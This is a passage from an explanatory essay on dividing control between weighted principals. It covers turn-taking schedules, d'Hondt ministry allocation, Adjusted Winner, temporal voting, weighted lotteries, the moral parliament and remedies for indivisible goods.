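| 2 | 0.090 | 0.500 | 0.400 | Ana |
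| 3 | 0.081 | 0.410 | 0.400 | Ana |
| 4 | 0.073 | 0.329 | 0.400 | Ben |
| 5 | 0.066 | 0.329 | 0.327 | Ana |
| 6 | 0.059 | 0.263 | 0.327 | Ben |
| 7 | 0.053 | 0.263 | 0.268 | Ben |

The claims always add up to the value of all the turns still to come, so with *m* principals, the largest claim is at least 1/*m* of that value. The next turn is worth a fraction of that value equal to 1 minus the discount factor. If this fraction is at most 1/*m*, the turn is never worth more than the claim of whoever takes it, so no claim goes below zero. The claims all shrink towards zero together, so everyone ends up with exactly the right amount.

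At a discount factor of 0.3, the method fails because no order of turns gives Ana 60% of the value. The first turn is worth 0.7 and all the later ones together are worth 0.3, so Ana gets at least 70% if she takes the first turn and at most 30% if Ben does.

The threshold guarantees that every mixture is possible, but a particular mixture may still be possible below it. At 0.4, the first turn is worth exactly 0.6, so Ana can take that turn and Ben all the rest. This split has the right value but would look very odd to anyone counting turns, because Ana gets only one.

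The two ways of measuring fairness lead to different schedules even at a discount factor of 0.9. After three turns in the table, Ana is 1.2 turns ahead of her entitlement by simple counting, which is three times the largest deviation in the five-turn schedule. The trustee may not need the precision of the table's schedule, because repeating Ana, Ben, Ana, Ben, Ana gives Ana 60.2% of the value at 0.9. The error grows when the principals are less patient, and at 0.5 the same pattern gives her 67.7%.

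### Keeping the remaining turns attractive

Sorin's algorithm gives each principal the right total share, but Ana gets her advantage early. After the third turn, her claim is 0.329 out of a remaining 0.729, or about 45%. Because each turn goes to whoever has the larger claim, the two claims stay close together from then on. Ana has a weight of 0.6 but will control roughly half of what is left, so she would leave the deal and negotiate a new 60/40 split if she could.

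Fudenberg and Maskin need to rule this out because they study repeated games, in which no trustee holds the players to an agreement. A player stays only if the remaining turns are worth more to it than what it could get by breaking away. Their second lemma shows that, for any chosen margin, if the discount factor is close enough to 1, some sequence of turns gives every player exactly the intended value at the start and keeps the value of the remaining turns within that margin of the target at every later date.

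Their construction replaces single turns with short cycles. At a discount factor of 0.9, the cycle Ana, Ben, Ana, Ben, Ana gives Ana 60.2% of its value, and the cycle Ben, Ana, Ana, Ana, Ben gives her 59.6%. The trustee can use Sorin's algorithm to mix these two cycles, treating each as one long turn, so that Ana gets exactly 60% overall. At the start of any cycle, her share of the remaining value is between 59.6% and 60.2%. Within a cycle, her share varies more but never falls below 53%, whereas in the earlier table it dropped to 45% after three turns.

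The cycles matter less for Ana and Ben because a trustee enforces their schedule. They would matter more in a two-party coalition government, which either party could bring down between elections.

### Trading turns

Everything above assumes that Ana and Ben are equally patient. If they aren't, both can gain by trading turns. *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* (Lehrer and Pauzner, 1999) shows that such trades typically allow outcomes that no mixture of single-turn results could provide.

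Suppose Ana's discount factor is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.3. Ben takes the first turn, and Ana takes every turn after that. Ben values the first turn at 70% of the total, and Ana values the remaining turns at 90%. Both therefore get more, by their own valuations, than their weights of 40% and 60%.

In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023) tested whether people find trades like this. They paired participants in a game with two good outcomes per round. One gave the first player six points and the second player one point, and the other reversed these amounts. If the players failed to coordinate, both got nothing. The researchers simulated impatience by giving each player a fixed chance of remaining active after every round, which has the same effect on expected earnings as a discount factor. Players could chat before each game began.

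When both players had the same chance of continuing, they mostly alternated. When both had only a 30% chance, they failed to coordinate more often because both wanted the high payment in the first round. When one player had a 30% chance and the other 90%, nearly all pairs traded, with the 30% player getting the high payment for the first two or three rounds and the 90% player getting it in every later round. In theory, their combined earnings are highest if they switch after two rounds. When the chances were 30% and 40%, alternation was still the most common pattern, usually with the 30% player going first, but a substantial fraction of pairs traded.

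These conditions favored trading because the players knew each other's discount factors and agreed on a plan in advance, and a player who had already collected the early rewards still earned a point per round by cooperating. In the trust, by contrast, Ben has nothing left to gain once his first turn is over. Lehrer and Pauzner prove that some trades that would benefit both sides can't be sustained without enforcement, however patient the players are.

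The exact schedules from Sorin's result may also not exist when the parties are unequally patient. Salonen and Vartiainen (2008), in *Valuating payoff streams under unequal discount factors*, model an endless series of prizes that each go to either a patient or an impatient player. With discount factors of 0.7 and 0.55, for instance, the pairs of values the players can reach are scattered points with gaps between them. The best available trade-offs also jump, so giving the patient player slightly more can make the impatient one much worse off. A trustee therefore can't choose any pair of values and expect some order of turns to produce it, although a lottery between schedules would fill the gaps.

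A trade also makes it less clear what 60/40 should refer to. Ben ends up with one turn out of infinitely many, which is a terrible result by the chairman standard, but he prefers it to two turns in every five. The trustee should allow the trade if the weights are meant to protect the principals' interests as the principals see them, but not if they are meant to guarantee each principal a continuing say.

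### Choosing ministries in turn

Domain division avoids the question of who goes first in time, because everyone has control of something from the start. Coalition governments do this when they distribute ministries among parties. The *d'Hondt method*, named after a nineteenth-century Belgian lawyer, sets the order in which the parties choose. Before each pick, it gives every party a score of

*S*/(1 + *M*),

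where *S* is the party's number of seats in parliament and *M* is the number of ministries it already holds. The party with the highest score chooses any ministry still available, and its score then falls.

Suppose Ana's party has 60 seats, Ben's has 40 and there are five ministries.

| Pick | Ana's score | Ben's score | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | Ana |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | Ben |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | Ana |
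| 4 | 20 | 20 | Tie |
| 5 | 15 or 20 | 20 or 13.3 | Whoever lost the tie |

Ana gets three ministries and Ben gets two, whoever wins the tie. If Ben wins it, the order is Ana, Ben, Ana, Ben, Ana, the same as in the schedule for sharing time.

Northern Ireland uses this method for most of its government. Under the Northern Ireland Act 1998, the party with the highest score selects a ministry and nominates one of its own members to run it. If two parties tie, first-preference votes at the last election replace seats in calculating their scores. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Understanding the D'Hondt Method* gives a fictional example in which five parties have 22, 20, 18, 15 and 15 seats. The formula covers seven ministries. The First Minister, deputy First Minister and justice minister are chosen in other ways, but the party that holds justice is treated as already having one ministry. In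 the example, this party has 18 seats, so its score starts at 9 and it gets the seventh pick. A party may decline its pick, which then passes to the party with the next highest score. An Assembly committee reviewed the system in 2013 and found no consensus for replacing it.

D'Hondt is less strict about proportionality than the chairman algorithm. Suppose one party has 60 seats and four others have 10 each. The large party's scores for five successive picks are 60, 30, 20, 15 and 12, all higher than 10, so it takes all five ministries, though its weight entitles it to three. In the chairman problem with five parties, the earliest deadline algorithm keeps each party within seven eighths of a turn of its exact share, so it would give the large party at most three of the five. Berthé and colleagues note that Tijdeman's algorithm is closely related to a different method of allocating seats, Balinski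 and Young's quota method.

The formula also counts every ministry equally, so two parties with 60 and 40 seats get three and two of five ministries, regardless of what each ministry is worth. Parties can express how much they care about finance or culture only through the order in which they choose.

### Dividing issues by points

A method that asks the parties how much they care can take such differences into account. The political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor designed one for two parties, called *Adjusted Winner*. Their 1999 patent, *Computer-based method for the fair division of ownership of goods*, describes it as a way to divide either goods or the issues in a dispute. Each party distributes 100 points across the issues to show how much it wants to get its way on each.

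Suppose Ana and Ben have to divide control over three areas of the trust's work.

| Issue | Ana's points | Ben's points | Who values it more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 60 | 30 | Ana |
| Hiring | 30 | 20 | Ana |
| Publicity | 10 | 50 | Ben |

Each issue first goes to whoever gave it more points. Ana gets buildings and hiring, worth 90 points to her, and Ben gets publicity, worth 50 to him. The procedure then moves issues from Ana to Ben until their totals are equal, starting with the one where Ana's points are the smallest multiple of Ben's. Buildings are worth twice as much to Ana as to Ben, and hiring only 1.5 times as much, so hiring moves first. If Ana keeps a fraction *x* of hiring, the totals are equal when

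60 + 30*x* = 50 + 20(1 − *x*),

which gives *x* = 0.2. Ana keeps a fifth of hiring, and each of them has 66 points. At most one issue ever needs to be split, as NYU's *Adjusted Winner* website explains, and no other division could give one party more points without giving the other fewer.

Equal totals are right for parties with equal weights. To adapt the procedure to 60/40, the trustee can stop when Ana's total is 1.5 times Ben's. She then keeps three quarters of hiring, and the totals are 82.5 and 55. Giving Ana 60% control of every issue and Ben 40% would produce only 60 and 40 points. The adapted procedure always does at least this well, because it finds the largest possible totals in the same ratio.

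Both parties do better here because they care about different things. If they had assigned their points identically, Ana would get 60 and Ben 40. *Some Results on Adjusted Winner*, by Pacuit, Parikh and Salame, proves more generally that both sides benefit as their valuations diverge.

The 100-point budget also makes Ana's and Ben's interests comparable, but only by assuming that getting everything is equally valuable to both, even if one of them barely cares about the trust. Adding up points works only if the issues are separate. If decisions about buildings determine how many people the trust can hire, control of hiring is worth less to whoever doesn't control buildings. The 2024 paper *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* studies decisions with links like this.

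Splitting an issue also requires a practical way to share it. Ana can't write three quarters of a hiring policy, but she can write the whole policy in three years out of four. Under that arrangement, the trustee needs a schedule for that issue.

### Fairness across many decisions

The methods so far give a principal control of a year, a ministry or part of an issue. A decision-maker can instead choose the outcome of each decision and check that everyone does well enough overall. *Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who disagree about both dinner and a film. Bob may accept Alice's choice of restaurant if he gets to choose the film.

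Conitzer and colleagues model a person's total utility as the sum of her utilities from the separate decisions. With *n* people of equal weight, her *proportional share* is 1/*n* of what she would get if every decision went her way. No rule can guarantee this, since if there is only one decision and two people want opposite things, one of them has to lose. Conitzer and colleagues therefore propose *proportionality up to one issue*. An outcome satisfies this if each person would reach her proportional share after changing at most one decision in her favour.

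Suppose Ana and Ben have equal weights and disagree about ten decisions that matter equally to both. Each has a proportional share of five wins, so the guarantee ensures at least four. The guarantee is much weaker when decisions differ in importance. If Ben gives one decision a value of 100 and each of the other nine a value of 1, his proportional share is 54.5. He could lose all ten and the outcome would still satisfy the guarantee, because winning the most important decision would give him 100, which is more than his share.

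Conitzer and colleagues define another guarantee that covers this case, the *round robin share*. It is what a person would get if everyone took turns settling one decision of their choice, he went last, and the others' decisions were worth nothing to him. Ben's round robin share is 5, since Ana might take the big decision first and leave him five of the small ones. Taking turns in this way satisfies both guarantees.

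But taking turns can miss compromises that both principals would prefer. Suppose there are two decisions, and in each one a principal values their own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.7. If each principal settles one decision, they get 1 each. If they choose the compromise both times, they get 1.4 each. Maximising the unweighted Nash product selects the compromises. Conitzer and colleagues prove that this method always satisfies proportionality up to one issue, and that no other outcome would make one person better off without making someone else worse off. However, it guarantees only a fraction of the round robin share, and the maximising outcome is computationally hard to find when there are many decisions.

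Researchers in *temporal voting* study how large groups make decisions one after another. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) credits Bulteau and colleagues with the first study of proportional representation in this setting. They adapted two conditions for electing committees, under which a group of voters who agree deserves representation in proportion to its size. A stronger condition of the same kind is *extended justified representation*. Suppose 100 voters make ten yearly decisions, and 40 of them support the same option every year. The condition requires that at least one of the 40 approve of four or more of the ten results. If the 40 agree in only five of the years, the minimum is two.

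If 60 voters form one solid bloc, 40 form another, and the two never support the same option, the larger bloc must get six of ten decisions and the smaller one four. Time-sharing gives the same totals, but here nobody has to name the groups in advance or assign them turns.

Solid blocs are rare, however. *Full justified representation* is a stronger condition that also protects groups whose members agree only in part. According to *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026), any sequence of results that meets this condition also meets extended justified representation. *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) examines how to find such results and verify them efficiently.

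Both conditions count the decisions each bloc approves of, so one decision can count for both blocs. If the trustee's health-education programme is on the ballot and both blocs support it, that decision counts towards each bloc's minimum. Under time-sharing, by contrast, the year goes to either Ana or Ben, not both.

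## How does a single lottery for control work?

A lottery for control works even when there is only one decision and nothing to divide, whereas time-sharing needs several turns and domain division needs several areas to control. The trustee writes Ana's name on six tickets and Ben's on four, draws one, and lets the winner direct the whole trust.

The same draw can settle an election. Amar (1995), in *Lottery Voting*, describes putting all the ballots from a district into a drum and pulling one out. The candidate on that ballot wins, so a candidate with 20% of the votes has a 20% chance. Every ballot is equally likely to decide the result, but supporters of a popular candidate are more likely to see their candidate win. Giving some voters extra ballots gives them more weight.

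When voters name only their favourites, the lottery is called *random dictatorship*. A voter has no reason to name anything but her real favourite, and a theorem about strategyproof voting singles out the rule for this reason. But the rule can miss good compromises. The draw gives Ana an expected 0.6 and Ben 0.4. Both would prefer the health-education programme, which each values at 0.7, but it can't win because it is nobody's favourite.

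### Bargaining before the draw

*Proportional chances voting* lets the parties negotiate before they vote. It comes from work on the *moral parliament*, an imaginary assembly for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. The philosopher Nick Bostrom outlined this parliament in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom 2009), crediting joint work with his colleague Toby Ord. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person acts on the result. Someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might give part of her income to reducing existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

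Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, specify the voting rule. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, delegates can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options or agree to support a compromise. Each option then has a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord note that this is mathematically similar to random dictatorship, since one way to run the lottery is to mix the votes and pick one at random. They avoid the word "dictator" because the winning vote may be for a compromise.

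With six delegates for Ana and four for Ben, the expected values are as follows.

| Ana's delegates vote for | Ben's delegates vote for | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics | Schools | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Programme | Programme | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Clinics | Programme | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| Programme | Schools | 0.42 | 0.82 |

Both sides do better if everyone votes for the programme. But each does better still by breaking the deal while the other keeps it, so they need a way to enforce their promises. Anyone designing an imaginary parliament can assume that delegates keep their word, but real voters would need something like an open ballot, so that each side can check how the other voted.

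The best deal may be a lottery between a compromise and one side's favourite option. A commenter in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online discussion of Bostrom's proposal, gives an example with two theories of equal weight. One theory rates a compromise at 90% of its ideal, and the other rates it at 40%. A lottery with a two-thirds chance of the compromise and a one-third chance of the second theory's favourite gives each theory 60%, compared with 50% from a fair coin toss between their favourites. Delegates could produce this lottery by splitting their votes two to one.

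### Kira's Dinner

Newberry and Ord's main example is Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She divides her credence among four views. Human Welfare counts only human wellbeing. Vertebrate Welfare also counts animals such as pigs but gives negligible weight to clams, and Animal Welfare counts pigs and clams alike. No Pork forbids eating pork under any circumstances. Kira would enjoy the pie most and the curry least.

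| View | Delegates | Dishes it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40 | Pie |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30 | Linguine |
| Animal Welfare | 10 | Curry |
| No Pork | 20 | Linguine or curry |

If Kira follows the theory she finds most probable, she orders the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50% chance. Newberry and Ord think maximising expected choiceworthiness would plausibly favour the curry, because much more is at stake under the theories that rule out the other dishes.

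Suppose everyone in the parliament votes for a permissible dish and No Pork's delegates choose the linguine. The pie then has a 40% chance, the linguine 50% and the curry 10%. Sixty delegates strongly oppose the pie, and under ordinary majority voting they could defeat it together and ignore the other 40. In a lottery, each vote for the pie adds one percentage point to its chance, so its opponents have a reason to bargain for every vote. Animal Welfare's ten delegates likewise have a reason to bargain for votes that would otherwise go to the linguine. Since nobody strongly objects to the curry, Newberry and Ord judge it the most plausible result.

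They acknowledge that the example lacks the detail for a formal verdict, and dinner alone doesn't give every delegate a reason to agree. The curry is Human Welfare's last choice, so its delegates would prefer any lottery that includes the other dishes to a guaranteed curry. They need something in return for giving up the lottery, but because they see only mild differences between the meals, a few votes on another motion might be enough.

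The parties could also agree on a new dish instead of holding the lottery. Suppose Human Welfare rates the pie at 1, the linguine at 0.5 and the curry at 0. The lottery is worth 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65 to its delegates, so they would accept a vegetarian dish that they rate at 0.7. The opponents of pork would welcome that dish because it removes the 40% chance of the pie.

### Pretending that a lottery will decide

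Bostrom adds an "extra trick": the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes always wins. The belief gives a majority a reason to make concessions, and the person avoids the drawbacks of actually randomising. Newberry and Ord adopt the same trick because a real lottery can select an option that almost everyone rejects. If 99 delegates vote for the curry and one holds out for the pie, Kira always gets the curry under this trick, whereas a real lottery would select the pie one time in a hundred.

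The drawback is that no proportional chance remains. If Ana's and Ben's delegates can't agree, clinics get six votes, schools get four, and clinics always win. Ben's delegates think they have a 40% chance when they have none. A commenter in the online discussion makes the same point about yes-or-no questions, where a small minority could never win but wouldn't know this. The weights still affect the deals delegates make, but without a deal, the largest group gets everything.

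The false belief can also harm the minority it is meant to help. Suppose the only available compromise is worth 0.65 to Ana and 0.35 to Ben. Ana's delegates would accept it because they expect 0.6 from the lottery, but Ben's would refuse because they expect 0.4. The vote then goes 60/40, and Ben gets nothing.

Another problem is that delegates who expect a lottery won't worry about splitting the vote. Suppose Animal Welfare's delegates persuade No Pork's to switch from linguine to curry. No Pork permits both dishes, so its delegates lose nothing by switching. The delegates believe they have raised the curry's chance from 10% to 30% and left the pie's chance unchanged. But there are now 40 votes for the pie, 30 for the linguine and 30 for the curry, so Kira orders the pie. Without this deal, the linguine would have won with 50 votes. Further bargaining might prevent this, but the delegates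 don't know they need it.

Bostrom describes the fake randomisation as a postulate, and Newberry and Ord say that real members of parliament would realise it was fake, at least over time. The trustee therefore can't rely on it with Ana and Ben. Once Ana knows that her six votes always win, she has no reason to offer Ben a compromise.

### One draw or many?

The trustee can draw once for the whole decade or once each year. Either way, Ana has a 60% chance of controlling any given year, so her expected number of years is the same, but the actual number varies much more with a single draw. The choice also affects what she and Ben can bargain over.

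Consider two parties with equal weights and two decisions. Getting its way on the first decision is worth 10 to one party and 1 to the other. On the second, the values are reversed. With a separate fair draw for each decision, each party expects

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5.

A single draw for both decisions gives the winner 11 and the loser 0, so each party again expects 5.5. If they instead agree that each will decide the matter it cares about more, both get 10 for certain.

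They can make this deal only if they consider both decisions before the first draw. If a single draw settles everything, they can bargain only before it, because the winner then has 11 and would lose by swapping. Separate draws let them keep bargaining, but they won't find the swap if they consider each decision in isolation.

Newberry and Ord see a dilemma closely related to the problem of small worlds. A parliament that considers each decision separately may make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another available series. Combining decisions reduces the problem, and a single decision about the person's whole life would remove it, but nobody could work through such a decision in practice. Newberry and Ord settle for using common sense and convening the parliament for decisions with significant moral stakes and reasonably well-defined options. This makes the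 method usable, but they offer no rule for which decisions to combine.

Some decisions can't be combined with others. A commenter in the online discussion imagines someone making one last important decision on her deathbed. On one theory, option A is vastly worse than option B, while on a slightly more probable theory, A is a tiny bit better. If the option with the most votes wins, she chooses A. Under a real lottery, B has almost a 50% chance of being chosen. Another commenter suggests that the delegates could bargain before they know which decisions will come up, so that each could give up influence over some possible decisions to gain it over others.

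A single draw does make policy more consistent, because one principal makes all the decisions. Separate draws can produce policies that make little sense together. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, suggests that voters decide on two policies together if each is useless without the other. If one merely complements the other, voters should learn the first result before the second vote. Losers might also keep bringing back the same proposal until it wins, so Saunders suggests protecting each result for a fixed period. Voters would set the length of that period when they vote on the policy, before they know who will benefit from the protection.

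### The case for proportional chances

One reason to match a principal's chance to its weight comes from the philosopher John Broome's work on fairness. In *Selecting people randomly*, Broome (1984) asks when fairness requires choosing at random among candidates for a good when there isn't enough for everyone. As Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*, Broome's theory is that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to how strong those claims are. A claim is a reason to give someone a good because it is owed to that person.

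If two people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, the only perfectly fair option is to give it to neither, which is usually too wasteful. A lottery is fairer than simply choosing one of them because it gives them equal chances, although only one gets the good. Broome calls this "a sort of surrogate satisfaction". Many readers take him to mean that a chance of the good is a substitute for the good itself. Piller argues that the lottery partly satisfies the requirement of fairness but not the loser's claim. On this reading, if Ben loses, he doesn't receive 40% of anything, but the trustee has treated him more fairly than by giving everything to Ana without a draw.

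Broome proposes giving people with unequal claims unequal chances. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects with the case of a medicine that could save either one person's life or another person's little finger. Even if the life matters a thousand times more, a weighted lottery still gives the person with the injured finger a small chance of winning. Hooker thinks it would be completely fair just to save the life.

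Piller agrees that a lottery is wrong when claims differ greatly, but argues that Broome's theory allows for this. At 51/49, giving the weaker claimant no chance would be seriously unfair, while letting that person win would be only slightly unfair. At 90/10, excluding the weaker claimant is less unfair, and letting that person win is much more unfair. Piller concludes that a weighted lottery is the fairest choice overall only when the claims are similar in strength. This gives some support to a 60/40 draw between Ana and Ben, but very little to one in which a side has a weight of 0.01.

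The theory also doesn't imply that larger groups should have larger chances. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one is to toss a coin. He adds that one should save the five anyway, because the greater good overrides fairness. His argument suits Ana's weight of 0.6 if that weight reflects the strength of her own claim to direct the money rather than the number of people who agree with her. Moral theories fit even less well, since Kira doesn't owe anything to Vertebrate Welfare.

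Ben Saunders offers an argument that does apply to the number of people on each side. His *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases* (2009) defends weighted lotteries for choosing which group of people to save. A later paper applies the idea to democracy and calls it *lottery voting*. Suppose three quarters of a society always prefer the cheaper policy and one quarter always prefer the more beautiful one. If they face four such decisions, majority rule gives all four to the larger group. Tossing a fair coin each time gives the smaller group two on average, which is more than its numbers justify. Drawing one vote at random each time gives it one on average.

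Saunders argues that democracy should give people equal influence over decisions but needn't satisfy them equally. Under majority rule, members of a permanent minority know before every vote that they will lose. Under lottery voting, they always have a chance of winning and can improve it by persuading others, even if their support only rises from 10% to 20%. The majority also has a reason to keep persuading people.

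Proportionality can mean that fewer people get their way in total. Suppose a group of five disagrees with a group of three on eight decisions. Under majority rule, each of the five gets their way eight times, for a total of 40, and the three never do. If the five decide five times and the three decide three times, the total falls to 34, but everyone gets their way on some decisions. Lottery voting doesn't guarantee this division, but over a long series each group will probably win some decisions.

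Saunders limits his defence to societies with a persistent minority, where the groups have conflicting interests and no option is terrible. When majorities keep changing, he thinks majority rule may well be better because it satisfies more people. He doesn't recommend drawing lots to settle questions of fact.

### When an option almost nobody supports wins

The most obvious objection to lottery voting is that it gives extremists a chance of winning. The blog post *chancy elections* (2009) gives the example of a fringe party with 1% of the vote, which would have a 1% chance of winning the presidency. The post proposes turning each vote into several tickets and drawing repeatedly.

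Repeated draws can reduce the danger, but they also make the chances less proportional. Suppose there are two options, and the first to be drawn twice wins. An option with 1% of the tickets then has about a 0.03% chance of winning. But Ben's chance also falls, from 40% to about 35%, and Ana's rises from 60% to about 65%.

Saunders replies that extremist policies are objectionable because they are unjust, not because they lack support. They would be just as unjust with a majority behind them. Democracies already use courts to strike down laws that violate rights, and they could do the same under lottery voting. If the courts work well, this removes the worst options, but it doesn't help with policies that are merely foolish.

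He also suggests a minimum level of support, perhaps 10%, below which an option has no chance. Many countries with proportional representation have a similar threshold for seats in parliament. In Kira's parliament, the curry would just qualify if only Animal Welfare's ten delegates voted for it. If Animal Welfare had nine delegates, the curry would have no chance without other votes, and they would lose much of their bargaining power. The threshold protects the decision-maker from fringe views, but it means the smallest principals no longer get proportional weight.

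Saunders's remaining reply is that people might vote more carefully if any vote could decide the result. Some people vote for extremist candidates as a protest because they expect those candidates to lose. Saunders cites a Palestinian voter who said he had voted for Hamas only to shock its rival, Fatah. But Saunders concedes that voters' response to a new system is hard to predict. The reply also doesn't apply to a moral parliament, whose delegates have no reason to cast protest votes.

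Newberry and Ord rely on bargaining to remove extreme options before the draw. Saunders considers the worry, which he credits to Clare Chambers, that a lottery may instead encourage extremism, because a group with a chance of getting everything it wants has no reason to accept half. On this view, majority rule forces parties to seek wider support.

Which effect is stronger depends on how good the compromise is and whether one group has a majority. In the lottery, Ana will accept the health-education programme, worth 0.7 to her, but would refuse one worth 0.5, because she can expect 0.6 without a deal. If the majority decides, she has no reason to accept either, since she can get clinics every time with her 60% of the votes. But if three groups had 40%, 30% and 30% of the votes, none could win a majority alone, and two of them might agree on a compromise that each likes less than its chance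 in a lottery.

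## What must be divisible for each method to work?

A lottery can settle a question as small as Kira's dinner because it divides nothing except chances. The other methods divide something in the world, and they work as intended only if the value that principals care about divides in the same way:

- A resource partition needs value that adds up over places or resources. Ana's 60% of the money has to bring her about 60% of what she would get from all of it, whatever Ben does with the rest.
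- Time-sharing needs value that adds up over periods. Six years of clinics have to be worth six tenths of ten years, even with gaps between them.
- Domain division needs subject areas that the trustee can decide separately, so that the best hiring policy doesn't depend on who runs the buildings.
- A lottery for control needs only principals who value a 60% chance of getting their way at 60% of getting it for certain, counting a loss as zero. Expected utility theory assumes this, whatever they want.

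Money divides to the cent, but what a principal wants from it may not.

### Divisible and indivisible choices

Plant, writing for the Happier Lives Institute, sorts these cases for a person undecided between two moral theories. The theories' priorities are convergent if they are the same, conflicting if pursuing one hinders the other, and unrelated if pursuing one does not affect the other.

| Priorities | Divisible resources | Indivisible resources |
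|---|---|---|
| Convergent | Do what both want | Do what both want |
| Conflicting | Trade | Trade over time, or the stronger theory wins |
| Unrelated | Split | Cannot occur |

Plant's example of unrelated priorities is a 60/40 split between reducing existential risk and relieving global poverty. His example of conflicting priorities is a theory that favours saving lives and another that favours a smaller population. Like Jane's two theories in the bed nets case, they do better to fund a shared second choice, here poverty relief. But if their budgets are very unequal, say £1,000 and £1, the richer theory may do better to ignore the other and lose a pound's worth of progress.

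The last cell is empty because parties come into conflict when they can't divide the resource. Ana and Ben have unrelated priorities as long as they are dividing money. If their aunt had left them a single building with room for a clinic or a school but not both, each could get their way only if the other didn't.

Plant's hardest case is a diner who would like to order factory-farmed meat. She has 40% credence in a view on which eating it is seriously wrong, and 60% in a view on which she may eat either the meat or a salad. She could order some of each, but that would be impractical and, on the first view, still much worse than a plain salad. Plant also rejects a lottery, because it ignores how much more the choice matters on one view than on the other. He proposes a deal across several decisions, in which she orders the salad and perhaps does more charity work in return. A long list of choices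 may be easier to divide between the views than a single meal. But the deal requires a later choice in which the strict view can concede something that is valuable on the permissive view. Without one, the diner may simply end up following the view in which she has more credence.

### Remedies for indivisible goods

The economist Peyton Young makes a similar point about physical things. Almost anything can go under the saw, but as Young (1994), in *Dividing the Indivisible*, explains, people call an object indivisible if it "loses much of its value when divided". His example is two heirs who inherit a painting by Picasso. He lists eight things they could do:

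- cut it in two
- toss a coin for it
- take turns hanging it
- keep it somewhere they both use, such as a shared stairway
- destroy it or give it away
- sell it and divide the money
- let one heir keep it and compensate the other
- give it to whoever has the best claim, such as the eldest

According to Young, lotteries, rotation, sale and compensation can all reflect unequal weights, but giving the painting away or awarding it to the best claimant can't.

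Sale and compensation replace the indivisible thing with money, which is easy to split. *Fair Division* (Meurer, 1999), a review of Young's *Equity* and another book, describes a painting with a market price of $400. Yves values it at $1,000 for sentimental reasons, while Zack cares only about its resale value. If Yves has a weight of 0.6, selling the painting gives him $240 and Zack $160. If Yves instead keeps it and pays Zack $400, he is $600 better off by his own valuation, and both do better than they would from a sale. But compensation requires Yves to have $400 in cash, and sale is impossible where no market exists, as with organs for transplant.

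Officials used several of these remedies when they divided the property of British India in 1947. Young reports that Pakistan received 17.5% of the cash and government debt and India 82.5%, roughly in line with their populations. Officials rounded these shares to 20% and 80% for chairs, typewriters and other movable goods. They also tore a dictionary in two, giving A–K to Pakistan and L–Z to India, which left neither side with a useful book. The Viceroy had twelve ceremonial carriages, six trimmed in gold and six in silver. An officer kept each set together and tossed a coin to assign them, and India won the gold set.

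Trade can repair some of the damage. When the University of Louvain in Belgium split along linguistic lines, its librarians gave alternate volumes on each shelf to the two new universities, breaking up sets of journals. The universities then swapped half-sets until they had whole ones.

A lottery avoids this waste, but people may not accept one. Young says lotteries are very rare when the stakes are high, because most people dislike risk and the loser feels envy and regret. In an Austrian survey about where to put a hazardous waste facility, 62% of respondents thought it inappropriate to draw lots among communities that were about equally suitable, while 93% thought some form of compensation appropriate. The survey asked about an equal-chance lottery for a burden, so it's only indirect evidence about a weighted lottery for control.

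### Thresholds, bans and averages

To see how much the kind of value matters, suppose Ben's aim varies while Ana always wants something that adds up, so she gets 0.6 under every method. In this table, Ben scores 1 if he does as well as he would by controlling everything, and 0 if he does no better than he would if Ana controlled everything.

| What Ben wants | Resource partition | Time-sharing | Lottery for control |
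|---|---|---|---|
| Schools, each worth as much as the last | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A bridge that costs $500,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A bridge that costs $300,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| No hunting anywhere on an estate, ever | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| One part of the estate where nobody ever hunts | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| High average welfare | 0.06 | 0.06 or 0.4 | 0.4 |

A bridge is a threshold project, because half a bridge is useless. Ben's share of the trust is $400,000 over the decade, whether he gets $40,000 a year or controls all the money for four years. That is too little for the more expensive bridge and more than enough for the cheaper one. The lottery gives him a 40% chance of funding whichever bridge he wants, which greatly improves his prospects if he wants the expensive one and greatly worsens them if he wants the cheaper one.

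Some thresholds apply to each year separately. If a clinic costs $80,000 a year to run, Ana can't keep one open on her annual $60,000. Under time-sharing, she has $100,000 in each of her six years, enough to run the clinic in all of them. She could also run it for that long under a partition if the trustee let her save, since her $600,000 in total would pay for seven and a half years. If the clinic loses its doctors whenever it closes, either arrangement helps only if she can run it for years without a break.

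Young gives a real threshold case. When the International Whaling Commission banned almost all whaling in 1982, it could have divided the few permitted whales among the whaling countries. He thinks a handful of whales would have been worth no more to Japan or Russia than none. The commission instead let the Alaskan Inuit, who depended on whales for food, continue their traditional hunt.

The ban in the table has its threshold at 100%. Suppose Ana and Ben also share control of a large estate. Ana values every acre and every year of hunting equally, while Ben wants a ban that counts only if it holds everywhere and always. If the trustee gives Ben 40% of the land, he bans hunting there, but Ana's guests hunt on the other 60%. If he instead gets 40% of the years, they hunt in the rest. Ana scores 0.6 and Ben 0 either way. Under a lottery, their expected scores are

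Ana: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

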